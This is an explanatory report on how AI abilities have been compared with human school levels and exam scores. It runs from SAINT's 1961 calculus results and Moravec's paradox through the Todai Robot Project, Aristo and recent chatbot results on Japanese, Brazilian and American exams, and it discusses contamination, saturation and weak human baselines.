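# Comparing AI progress with human educational levels, and how well the comparison predicts

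## School levels as a measure of machine ability

People often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities by naming a stage of human education or working life, which this report calls a *school-level comparison*. They might say a program works at the level of a preschool child, a high-school student, a college freshman or a junior employee. "PhD-level" is now the best-known label of this kind. The comparison usually relies on an *exam milestone*, a particular score on a particular human exam that people treat as a marker of progress. Because the stages of schooling come in a fixed order, the comparison is also easy to use for forecasting. If last year's system was at the level of a high-school student and this year's is at the level of a graduate, the level of a researcher seems to be next. People have made such comparisons for nearly as long as AI research has existed, and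 some of the reasons for caution are almost as old.

### Score, ability and forecast

The sentence "this program is at the level of a college freshman" can mean three things. It can mean that the program got a certain mark on a test that freshmen take, which anyone can check by looking at the marks. It can also mean that the program can do what such a freshman can do, on the test and off it, which requires evidence from outside the test. Finally, it can be a forecast that programs will reach the next level, sophomore or graduate, by some date. The forecast needs a reason to think that machines move through the same levels as students, at a predictable pace.

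James Slagle, a doctoral student of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote SAINT (Symbolic Automatic Integrator) for his 1961 thesis, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*. Integration means working back to a formula from its rate of change. For example, integrating 2x gives x² plus a constant. Students learn a set of methods for this and, with practice, a feel for which one to try. SAINT used many of the same methods and rules of thumb. In the abstract of his journal article of the same title, Slagle reported that SAINT solved 52 of the 54 problems he tried from MIT's freshman calculus finals, taking an average of two minutes each. He put the program at about the level of a good college freshman.

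Slagle compared SAINT with college freshmen only on elementary integration problems, and within that limit the comparison was fair. It does not extend to other abilities. A freshman who solves 52 of 54 such problems can almost certainly also turn a question in plain English into an integral, follow next week's lecture and write a page about a novel, while SAINT could only solve integrals. Nor could anyone have used the result to predict when a machine would match a college sophomore. Joel Moses's *Symbolic Integration* described a successor that handled all but two of the problems SAINT had solved. It replaced SAINT's trial of likely methods with a purely algorithmic procedure and ran between a hundred and a thousand times as fast. These changes made it a better tool for integration but did not bring it closer to a sophomore's general abilities.

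### What a school level tells about a person

A school level is much more informative about a student than about a machine. Schooling is cumulative. Students learn arithmetic before algebra and algebra before calculus, so a good mark in calculus is evidence of years of earlier learning. Students who do well in one subject also tend to do better than average in others, so a single exam supports a reasonable guess about work it did not cover.

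Makers of good tests have also checked them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The makers decide what trait they want to measure and write questions for a particular population. They give the questions to a sample of that population, estimate how strongly each answer depends on the trait, revise the set and repeat. They finish this process before using the scores to predict how other members of the same population will behave. The restriction to one population matters even among people. For example, the SAT, the American college-admission test, is unsuitable for young children because its makers built it for older adolescents.

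An exam can also leave out a great deal that every candidate knows. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) makes this point about school science tests. Examiners write these tests to distinguish between students, so they seldom test knowledge that every human has. A physics examiner can safely assume that a student knows that dead cows stay dead. Whether a program knows this is a separate question, and the exam contains little that would answer it.

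Sühr and colleagues conclude that when a language model (a program that learns to produce text from very large collections of writing) takes a human test, nobody has established that its score means what it usually would. Researchers would need to show *measurement invariance*, meaning that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in two groups, and *construct validity*, the degree to which the test measures the ability its makers claim it does. The score can still be useful. SAINT solved the integrals, which mattered to anyone with integrals to solve, but that success does not justify inferring that it had a freshman's other abilities.

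### Evans's analogy program and the reading of scores

Thomas Evans, of the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories, soon produced a comparison with actual school grades. His program ANALOGY, described in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964), worked on a type of question common in intelligence tests: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these answer figures? The program splits each drawing into objects, finds their relative positions (inside, above, to the left) and identifies which objects match after being rotated, resized or mirrored. It then writes a rule that changes A into B and loosens the rule just enough for it to change C into exactly one of the answers. If several rules survive, it takes the one that keeps the most detail. In Evans's worked example, figure A has a dot above a triangle with a rectangle inside it. In figure B, the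 dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. ANALOGY applied the same change to C and chose the same answer as everyone Evans had consulted.

To compare the program with people, Evans needed a *human baseline*, the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. He had scores for a large population of college-preparatory students on a test of 30 such questions, where the median rose from 17 in 9th grade to 20 in 12th. ANALOGY had never taken a complete test for which he had scores. He estimated that it could solve between 15 and 20 of the questions, and perhaps 25 after improvements that he had largely worked out. A person also had to encode every drawing for the program as line segments and arcs, while the students looked at the page. Evans thought a quite "unintelligent" scanning program could do this encoding. Even so, it would be generous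 to call the program "high-school level", because its score was an estimate and it did not have to see the figures.

His numbers also show how little the grades differ. A *percentile* is the share of a reference group that scores below a certain mark. A score of 20 on this test is at the 50th percentile among 12th-graders and at a higher percentile among 9th-graders. MIT Technology Review's *IQ Test Result: Advanced AI Machine Matches Four-Year-Old Child's Score* (2015) explains that testers rate people against a database of other people's results, and that they must design a new test and collect new results for each age group. Comparing a machine with a different group can therefore change its percentile, even if the machine stays the same.

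The median score on Evans's test rose by three questions over three years of high school. On a calculus paper, the same three years might account for nearly all the marks. School grades form an *ordinal scale*, which gives the order of the steps but not their size, so nobody can add the steps up or extend them into the future. Suppose ANALOGY had gone from 17 to 20 in one year. A forecaster might have counted this as a gain of three grades and expected three more the year after, which would put it in the third year of college. But the 25 that Evans hoped for, five more problems than 20, was above the median of every grade he listed and matched no later stage of education that anyone had measured.

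Later work in AI relies mostly on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems. Some benchmarks borrow their questions or labels from school. The total score can depend heavily on which questions the makers include. Sühr and colleagues count 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. A plain average over all questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, and there is no obvious reason for this if the score is meant to represent general intelligence.

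Two further problems affect both benchmarks and exams. *Saturation* is the point at which the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. SAINT's 52 out of 54 was already close to it. Moses's much faster program failed on two of the problems that SAINT had solved, so the scores alone would not have shown the advance. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the data from which a model learns, so that the model may have memorized a right answer. Davis gives a very similar example from before large language models. A New York science test for 4th-graders asks for the name of the movement of soil by wind or water. A web search for almost exactly that phrase returned dozens of pages that gave it as the definition of erosion. A program may therefore find the right word only by matching a string, without having learned anything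 about soil as a ten-year-old would have.

### Down the ladder

Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues gave the verbal part of a preschool intelligence test to ConceptNet, a system that MIT researchers had been developing since the 1990s to give computers some understanding of the everyday world. According to MIT Technology Review, its score matched that of a four-year-old, and Davis notes that the questions had been preprocessed first. Over half a century, the labels given to machines thus went down in level, from a good college freshman in 1961 to something like a high-school student in 1964 and a four-year-old in the 2010s.

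Nobody meant these programs as a series, and ConceptNet's questions were far more open-ended than an integral. But a scale that allows such a sequence is a poor measure of progress over time. It reflects *uneven ability*, which is strength on some tasks together with failure on others that people find easier. Writers on current models often call this "jagged" intelligence.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

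In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The pure reasoning programs did their jobs about as well and as fast as college freshmen. The best robot programs did much worse than a six-month-old child, taking hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failing completely. The gap remained nearly two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could have built only a complicated and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

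Moravec thought reasoning programs resembled students only on the surface. In *Ripples and Puddles*, on the website Edge, he likened the Logic Theorist of 1956 to a novice logician and a geometry program of 1963 to a fair human geometer, but he called computers "shallow bowls". He gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are well organized for it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms. They seemed good at it only because they had no competition. The web page *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces a later passage in which he pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction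 on the peaks. People live on the peaks, so the tasks lower down take them effort.

Much of school happens on that lower ground, because teachers spend their time on what takes children effort and examiners ask about what separates one candidate from another. If Moravec's landscape is even roughly right, exams largely test what is easiest for machines. Davis reached a similar conclusion by looking at test design. Some of his 2015 examples of questions computers could not answer, such as whether one can fold a watermelon, are now dated, but his argument about what examiners leave out does not depend on them.

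The problem with forecasting by school level was already plain when Moravec wrote. Children learn to see and grasp objects, then to talk, then to read, and much later to do integral calculus, but machines could do integral calculus before any of the others. A machine's success at a late human stage was therefore no evidence that it had passed through the earlier ones, and the next human stage was no guide to what machines would do next. The time people take between stages was also no guide to how long machines would take, since the four years between a freshman and a graduate reflect how people learn and how colleges arrange their courses.

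Moravec used other scales for his own forecasts. In 1991 he expected robots with the competence of reptiles in 2000–2010, a capacity to learn like small mammals by 2020, perhaps the wits of monkeys by 2030, and humanlike reasoning in the decade after that. He tied these stages to computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the human retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second. He multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and concluded that cheap machines would have the hardware for human performance in the 2020s. Because computing power has a unit, it can be extrapolated, unlike school grades, but it doesn't show whether anyone knows how to program the hardware.

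The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that Moravec's paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which problems will turn out easy or hard. He may well be right, since Moravec fitted the evolutionary explanation to results he already knew. But this objection does not support forecasting by school level. If the order in which machines acquire skills depends on what researchers choose to work on, a forecaster has to study those choices, and researchers do not choose their problems in the order of a school curriculum.

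## Programs built to pass university entrance exams

In 2011 the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo started the Todai Robot Project, led by Noriko Arai, to write a program that could get into the University of Tokyo ("Todai" for short). The goals were for the program to get high marks by 2016 on the National Center Test for University Admissions, a nationwide multiple-choice test, and to pass the university's own written exam in 2021. Few forecasts about AI have been so easy to check, because outsiders set the exams and NII published the marks.

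The researchers thought a program could pass the exam without mastering everything a student learns on the way. In NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's sub-directors, said they had picked the entrance exam partly because it relies less on common sense than an elementary-school exam does. He gave the example of a problem that asks how many days a factory building 3 cars a day needs to build 12. Computers of the time had trouble turning this into a formula, he said, because they lacked basic knowledge about cars and factories, and integrals were far easier for them. His colleague Tetsunari Inamura described a metal rod with beans stuck to it by dabs of butter and a candle under one end. A schoolchild can work out the order in which the beans fall, but Inamura expected that a program able to pass the University of Tokyo exam would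 still fail this question, and that researchers would then have to move on to elementary-school problems.

### A separate solver for each subject

NII's system, Torobo-kun, was a collection of programs. Teams from universities and companies each worked on the subjects that suited their research, and NII counted the best team's mark in each subject.

NII's *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値76.2を記録！* (2016) describes the two stages of the mathematics program. It first translated the Japanese text of a question into a logical formula, then passed the formula to a solver. The solver's main method was quantifier elimination, which rewrites a statement containing "there is an x such that" or "for every x" as an equivalent statement without the x. For example, "there is a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. The method covers any problem about real numbers that consists of polynomial equations and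 inequalities, and the team added special solvers for sequences and statistics. The physics program simulated the situation in the question, such as a weight on a spring, and picked the answer closest to the result. For history, a program had to determine whether a statement in the question matched something in its stored texts, which might use quite different words.

In 2016 Torobo-kun took a mock Center Test. Japanese test companies report a *deviation score*, on which the average is 50 and each standard deviation is 10 points. The table shows the marks from NII's *センター試験模試6科目で偏差値50以上* (2016).

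| Subject (maximum mark) | Student average, 2016 | Torobo-kun, 2016 | Deviation score, 2016 | Deviation score, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (200) | 96.8 | 96 | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 54.4 | 70 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 46.5 | 59 | 55.5 | 65.8 |
| English, written (200) | 92.9 | 95 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| English, listening (50) | 26.3 | 14 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Physics (100) | 45.8 | 62 | 59.0 | 46.5 |
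| Japanese history (100) | 47.3 | 52 | 52.9 | 54.8 |
| World history (100) | 44.8 | 77 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| Total (950) | 454.8 | 525 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

A deviation score of 57.1 would put Torobo-kun ahead of about three-quarters of the students if their totals followed a bell curve. The test company gave it at least an 80 percent chance of admission to some department at 535 of 756 universities. Only 23 of these were among the 172 national and public universities, a group that includes the University of Tokyo.

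Some of the marks depended heavily on human help. People translated the physics questions into machine-readable form by hand. In the two mathematics papers, they filled gaps in the program's dictionary and corrected some of its readings. NII reported that without these corrections the program would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper, below the student average.

The program did far better on a mock of the University of Tokyo's written mathematics exam for science applicants. With no human help, it fully solved four of the six problems and scored 80 out of 120, while the students averaged 30.8. It left two problems blank, one on probability with a recurrence and one on limits with integrals, because such problems seldom reduce to polynomial conditions. Its deviation scores on such mocks from 2013 to 2016 were 61.2, 55.7, 44.3 and 76.2. A different cram school set the 2015 mock, so the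 scores are not strictly comparable, but nobody could have predicted the 2016 score from the previous three.

### Where the program failed

Torobo-kun's weak marks were mostly in language. On English listening it got little more than half the student average, and on a history essay of up to 540 characters it got 3 marks out of 20, while students averaged 4.6. After the 2014 tests, NII (2014) had listed what the English program still needed to learn: how to follow the content of reviews and advertisements, what characters in a story feel, and how context changes meaning. Miyao had pointed out other obstacles in advance, saying that choosing a natural reply in a conversation is hard without experience of conversations, that ethics questions often require common sense, and that any subject may include a photograph, a graph or a comic strip.

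These failures all happened because a solver can work on a question only after it has been converted into a form the solver accepts, and the researchers had no such form for a passage about someone's feelings. In 2013 Takuya Matsuzaki of the mathematics team hoped to start with questions that were easy for computers and gradually widen the range until the program reached a passing score. This plan worked surprisingly well for written mathematics, but after five years the program was still only about average in English and Japanese.

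In February 2016, the Government of Japan (2016) published an interview with Arai that still gave 2021 as the target. According to Glocal Khabar, the team announced in November that it would suspend the mock Center Tests. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, a 2019 paper on a rival exam program, cites a press report that the project ended partly because it was difficult to build a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The totals in the table fit that explanation, since the project's program gained 14 marks between 2015 and 2016 but fell slightly relative to the students.

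A presentation on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office focused instead on why high-school students, who ought to understand meaning, lose to an AI that does not. The researchers had begun testing whether teenagers could understand passages from their own textbooks. If many could not, the program's lead over them partly reflected how well candidates can score on the exam without understanding what they read.

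The telecommunications company NTT and its university partners continued the work on English with a different method. They used XLNet, a language model already trained on a huge amount of text that needed only a little further training on exam questions. NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports that XLNet alone got 154 out of 200 on the 2019 Center Test, a deviation score of 57.0, and that methods tailored to particular question types raised this to 185, or 64.1. For questions about which sentence does not belong in a passage, for example, the team made practice material by shuffling sentences in ordinary texts. Questions about leaflets, charts and conversations remained difficult.

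### Aristo and the science exams

In 2016 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, ran a public contest on eighth-grade multiple-choice science questions. The best entry answered 59.3 percent correctly. In 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, scored more than 90 percent on New York State's eighth-grade Regents science exam and more than 83 percent on the twelfth-grade one, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019).

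Aristo combined several solvers that all attempted the same questions. Some searched a large collection of text for passages that linked the question to one of the answers. Others reasoned over facts extracted from text, or over simple relations such as "more friction, less speed". The newest were language models similar to XLNet, with extra training on science questions. Each solver scored every answer, and Aristo learned from practice questions how much weight to give each solver. The language models contributed most of the improvement.

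The percentages cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Aristo did not attempt the diagram or written-answer questions, which a student cannot skip, so its "A" covers only part of the exam. Davis's 2015 objection that science exams omit what every child already knows also applies to the questions Aristo did attempt.

Aristo took both exams in the same year, and its scores differed by less than ten points. The two groups of students are four years of schooling apart, but Aristo needed neither four more years of development nor a new design to get from one exam to the other.

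In 2016, both the contest result and the end of the mock Center Tests had suggested that reading was a long-term obstacle. Pretrained language models overcame much of it within three years, but pessimism about entrance exams lasted longer. Torobo-kun was meant to enter university in 2021. In August of that year, *From LSAT* (2021) argued that work on such exams had hit a bottleneck in common-sense reading and general intelligence, and that the programs could not get into leading universities.

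### General models on the Tokyo exam

The programs that eventually passed the University of Tokyo's exam were general chatbots. LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that helps businesses adopt AI, has run the best-known tests. *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores* (2026), a Kyodo news agency report in The Straits Times, describes them. GPT-4, whose exam results in English had made headlines in 2023, scored below the passing minimum in 2024. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, passed in 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam and 452 on the humanities exam. The highest scores among students admitted that year were 453 and 434.

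The university set the questions, but teachers from Kawai Juku, a large cram school, marked the models' written answers. LifePrompt then added the results of the national multiple-choice test, which counts for 110 of the 550 points. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026) cites a report by the newspaper Nikkei that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 in science. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the third model tested, did not beat the top student in science, according to VietNamNet's *ChatGPT vượt điểm thí sinh thật trong kỳ thi đầu vào* (2026).

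A second test makes the result more credible. Nagase, which runs the cram school Toshin, gave the exam to three models on the days in February when students sat it, before answers could spread online. Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026) reports that all three scored above 80 percent in both streams, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at nearly 90 percent. Nagase wrote its own model answers and marking scheme, and it sells AI-based courses, so it is not a disinterested examiner. But two companies with different markers reached much the same conclusion, and the scores were well above the usual passing line of around 60 percent.

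The models showed weaknesses in both tests. GPT-5.2 got only 25 percent on essay-style questions in subjects like world history. Nagase's markers found that the models tended to summarize a historical source when they were supposed to recast it in a historian's terms. Claude worked out the formula for a region in the plane but could not draw the region.

The models now score close to the maximum on the multiple-choice test that succeeded the one Torobo-kun had practised for. bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 97 percent across 15 subjects in January 2026, with full marks in nine. For one common choice of subjects, the Inquirer reports scores of 66 percent in 2024, 91 percent in 2025 and 97 percent in 2026. The 2027 score can therefore show very little further progress.

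Results also depend on which product the tester uses. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, put 74 English and mathematics questions from South Korea's November 2026 entrance exam to three services. A paid version of Claude running Opus 5.5 answered all 74 correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Jung did not hold settings or tools constant, so the results do not reliably rank the services, but they are a reason to be wary of general claims that "AI can now pass" an exam.

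### Brazil's exams and the student baseline

The most systematic recent study, *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025), tested 20 models in August 2025 on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian entrance exams held between 1981 and 2025. The best model, OpenAI's o3 Pro, answered 94.6 percent correctly, and the average over all models was 81.3 percent. Mathematics was the weakest subject, with an average of 62.7 percent, although o3 reached 93.8. The models averaged 86.2 percent on the national exam, ENEM, but only 68.1 and 61.4 percent on the entrance exams of two engineering institutes.

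Godoy compares the models with Brazilian students on ENEM 2024. All 20 beat the students in humanities, natural sciences and languages, and the weakest model fell behind them only in mathematics. However, the human baseline is unreliable. Godoy took the students' scores from a paper dated August 2024, and students did not sit that year's ENEM until November, so the scores must come from earlier exams. He also removed every question that needed a picture, but students had to answer those. The old exam papers are public, and Godoy acknowledges that contamination may have raised the models' scores. The best models' lead over an average student is probably too large for these flaws to explain, but the comparison shows little about how the weaker models compare with students in mathematics.

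### The date and the route

In 2011, NII forecast that a program would pass in 2021, and according to Kyodo one first passed in 2025. (Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a company official as saying that ChatGPT was outside the passing range "last year", but he also speaks of two years of progress, so he probably meant 2024.) An error of four years on a ten-year forecast is small by the standards of AI. The project was much less accurate about how a program would pass. It expected to succeed by extending its solvers from one type of question to the next, but the program that passed was a model trained for other purposes, nine years after the team had stopped its mock tests. Anyone who revised the forecast in 2016 based on the team's experience would have been too pessimistic.

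The order in which programs mastered the subjects was no easier to predict. Torobo-kun was strong in written mathematics and world history and weak in languages. The general models of 2025 were strongest in the humanities and languages and weakest in mathematics. A year later, GPT-5.2 got full marks in mathematics but did badly on history essays. The o1 model that passed in 2025 scored 38 out of 120 on the science mathematics paper, less than half of Torobo-kun's score on its 2016 mock exam. The papers differ, but Torobo-kun, which never came close to admission, may well have been better at mathematics than o1, the first program to earn it.

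A pass by a purpose-built program is very weak evidence about how it would do at the next educational level. Torobo-kun earned its mathematics marks with a method for polynomial conditions, and a first-year university course would have needed new solvers, a new dictionary and new teams. A general model's pass is better evidence because one system answered all the subjects, from images of the printed questions in LifePrompt's test, and nobody had to write a solver for each subject. It is reasonable to expect such a model to do well on other written questions with known answers, including many from university courses.

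LifePrompt draws a much bolder conclusion. In slides for a Tokyo education meeting in October 2025, its head, Satoshi Endo, cited the exam results as evidence of an era in which anyone can cheaply hire a Todai-level brain. But a Todai graduate can also remember last month's meeting, notice that a request makes no sense and learn the job, and the exam tests none of these abilities. Satoshi Kurihara, head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, objected to the contest itself. In Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*, he compared the models' high scores to a calculator's speed at arithmetic and said that people remain better at creating new value. The comparison understates the abilities of a system that writes out mathematical arguments for a marker. But he is right that the score alone cannot support Endo's conclusion, which needs evidence of how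 the models perform at work.

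## GPT-4's results on school and professional exams

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and published its scores on 34 exams and similar tests, from high-school biology to the American bar exam. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later drew on such scores to place the model at the level of a "smart high schooler". Several people had predicted when a machine would do this well, and most had expected it later.

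### Forecasts made before the release

In mid-2022, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to train an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam without specific preparation for its questions. High-school students in the United States take AP exams after college-level courses and are graded from 1 to 5. In his essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, reprinted by SHRM, Gates explained that he picked biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as recall. He expected OpenAI to need two or three years, but it took only a few months. Zee News reports that at a meeting in September, Gates watched OpenAI's model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and write what he considered outstanding answers to six open-ended ones.

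Bill Gates had told OpenAI that passing the AP Biology exam would be a true breakthrough, but passing was easier than he thought. A 3 usually counts as a pass. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a 4 for GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, and a 5 for GPT-4.

In December 2022, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, predicted that ChatGPT would get a C- on his labor economics midterm, the grade he normally gives students who repeat slogans without understanding them. He gave its answers 31 out of 100 in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. He then made a bet with Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research institute Epoch AI.

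Caplan set out the terms of his bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By January 30, 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it on the same scale as his students. If it earns an A or A- on at least five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid his stake in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam is flawed or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one.

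Caplan's main reason was his estimate that new technologies overpromise and underdeliver at least 95 percent of the time. A reader objected in a comment on the post that anyone who reasons this way will always predict failure and nearly always be right, but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He did not concede, because he still gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. He also suspected at first that his own blog post, which contained the answers, was in the training data. In April, Caplan (2023) reported a second trial in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and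 Gets an A*. He graded GPT-4's answers to his latest undergraduate exam at 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A.

Caplan knew that he was grading a machine, but he had bet on a low mark, so bias is unlikely to explain the As. On the first midterm, GPT-4 scored 42 marks more than ChatGPT, and 12 of these came from two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued, on which it got full marks. Another question asked whether mechanics' wages rise if the government licenses mechanics without improving their work. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer, as ChatGPT had, and got 3 out of 10 because it failed to apply basic supply and demand, which a student near the top of the class would probably have managed.

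The longest-range forecast came from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a paper on a later survey, lists the milestone as a history essay. Opinions differed widely in the 2016 survey, where four respondents' estimates of the time until AI had an even chance of writing the essay ranged from one year to ten.

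If an AP exam is a fair test of this milestone, AI reached it about three years before the researchers' predicted date of 2026. GPT-4 earned a 5 in AP US History, and its written answers got about 95 percent of the marks. In AP English Literature, though, its written answers got only 39 percent. GPT-5.2 still did badly on the University of Tokyo's history essays in 2026, so the predicted date may turn out to have been too early for harder essays.

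### The exam table

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent official papers or practice exams that it bought, and did not train the model specifically for them. For multiple-choice questions, the testers showed the model a few worked examples, let it write an explanation, and took the letter it chose. For most exams, they adjusted this method on one paper, then ran a second paper once for the final score. For written questions, they gave a simple instruction and took a single answer. One or two contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the formal essays, and the testers marked other answers against the official rubrics. If a written question included a picture, the testers described it in words.

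They then combined the marks into an overall score, using each exam's own formula or the best substitute they could find. They estimated percentiles from the latest published scores of human candidates. An AP percentile is a range because many candidates share a grade. About 15 percent of biology candidates get a 5, so a 5 covers the 85th to the 100th percentile. The table gives some of the results, with percentiles in brackets.

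| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 / 400 (10th) | 298 / 400 (90th) |
| LSAT (law-school admission) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 154 / 170 (63rd) | 169 / 170 (99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 (54th) | 4 / 6 (54th) |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal | 43 / 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 / 150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Biology | 4 (62nd–85th) | 5 (85th–100th) |
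| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP US History | 4 (74th–89th) | 5 (89th–100th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest) | 36 / 150 (10th–19th) | 30 / 150 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 (4th–8th) | 60 / 150 (45th–66th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

The results in the last column don't match any single school level. GPT-4 would have ranked among the best of the biology semifinalists, already a select group, but near the bottom of an English literature class. On the AMC 10, a contest for students up to tenth grade, it got 5 of 25 questions right, the score expected from guessing among five options. On the AMC 12, for older students, it got 10 right. A student would be expected to do better on the AMC 10, though with so few questions the difference could be luck.

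The size of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also depends on the exam and the measure. GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher on the bar exam, moving from a failing score to one among the best, but no higher on GRE Writing. The improvement looks modest when measured by AP passes, since GPT-3.5 already scored a 3 or better on ten of the 15 AP exams that OpenAI ran, and GPT-4 did so on thirteen.

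OpenAI extrapolated from much smaller models to accurately predict GPT-4's average error in guessing the next word and its success rate on most of a set of coding problems. It made no comparable forecast of the exam scores. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" says that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

GPT-4 may have scored well on old exam papers because their questions were in its training data, and OpenAI checked for this contamination. It searched the training data for fragments of up to 50 characters from each question, recalculated the scores without the questions that matched, and reported whichever score was lower. On the LSAT, 39 percent of the questions matched, but GPT-4 did better on the rest. More than 75 percent matched in GRE Writing, AP English Literature and AP English Language, which were among its weakest results. Familiar questions therefore do not seem to explain its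 strong results. However, the search could miss reworded questions, and outsiders could not repeat it because OpenAI did not disclose the training data.

Newer exams avoid this problem. India held the 2023 JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for its elite engineering colleges, in June, after GPT-4's release. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 got 49 of 229 marks, about a fifth, on the questions without images. The same share of marks on the whole exam would place it somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentiles, so a model can reach a high percentile while failing most of the questions.

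A large study of Polish medical exams found an improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 at least as big as the one OpenAI reported. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 on exams of 120 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 60 percent. GPT-3.5 passed none of the 297 exams, the earlier version of GPT-4 passed 184, and the later version passed 222. The earlier version failed every exam in eight specialties, five of them branches of dentistry, a weakness that the label "doctor-level" would have hidden.

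### Four percentiles for one bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam has 200 multiple-choice questions and a written half, with six essays and two longer tasks that supply the necessary legal materials. Each half is worth 200 of the 400 points, and the usual pass mark is 270. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for the written half.

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito had tested an earlier model in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022). The model trailed human candidates by about 17 percent on the multiple-choice half, but it reached the average passing rate in evidence and torts, and its second choice was often right when its first was wrong. They worked with Casetext, a legal AI company, to test GPT-4. Casetext had recently launched a GPT-4-based assistant for lawyers, so it stood to gain from a good result (LawNext, 2023).

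OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10 percent of candidates on the bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace this figure. OpenAI gave no source for it, and the organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The only clue was a footnote in a draft by Katz and his colleagues, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam. The best-known such charts come from Illinois, whose bar exam was similar, and the chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

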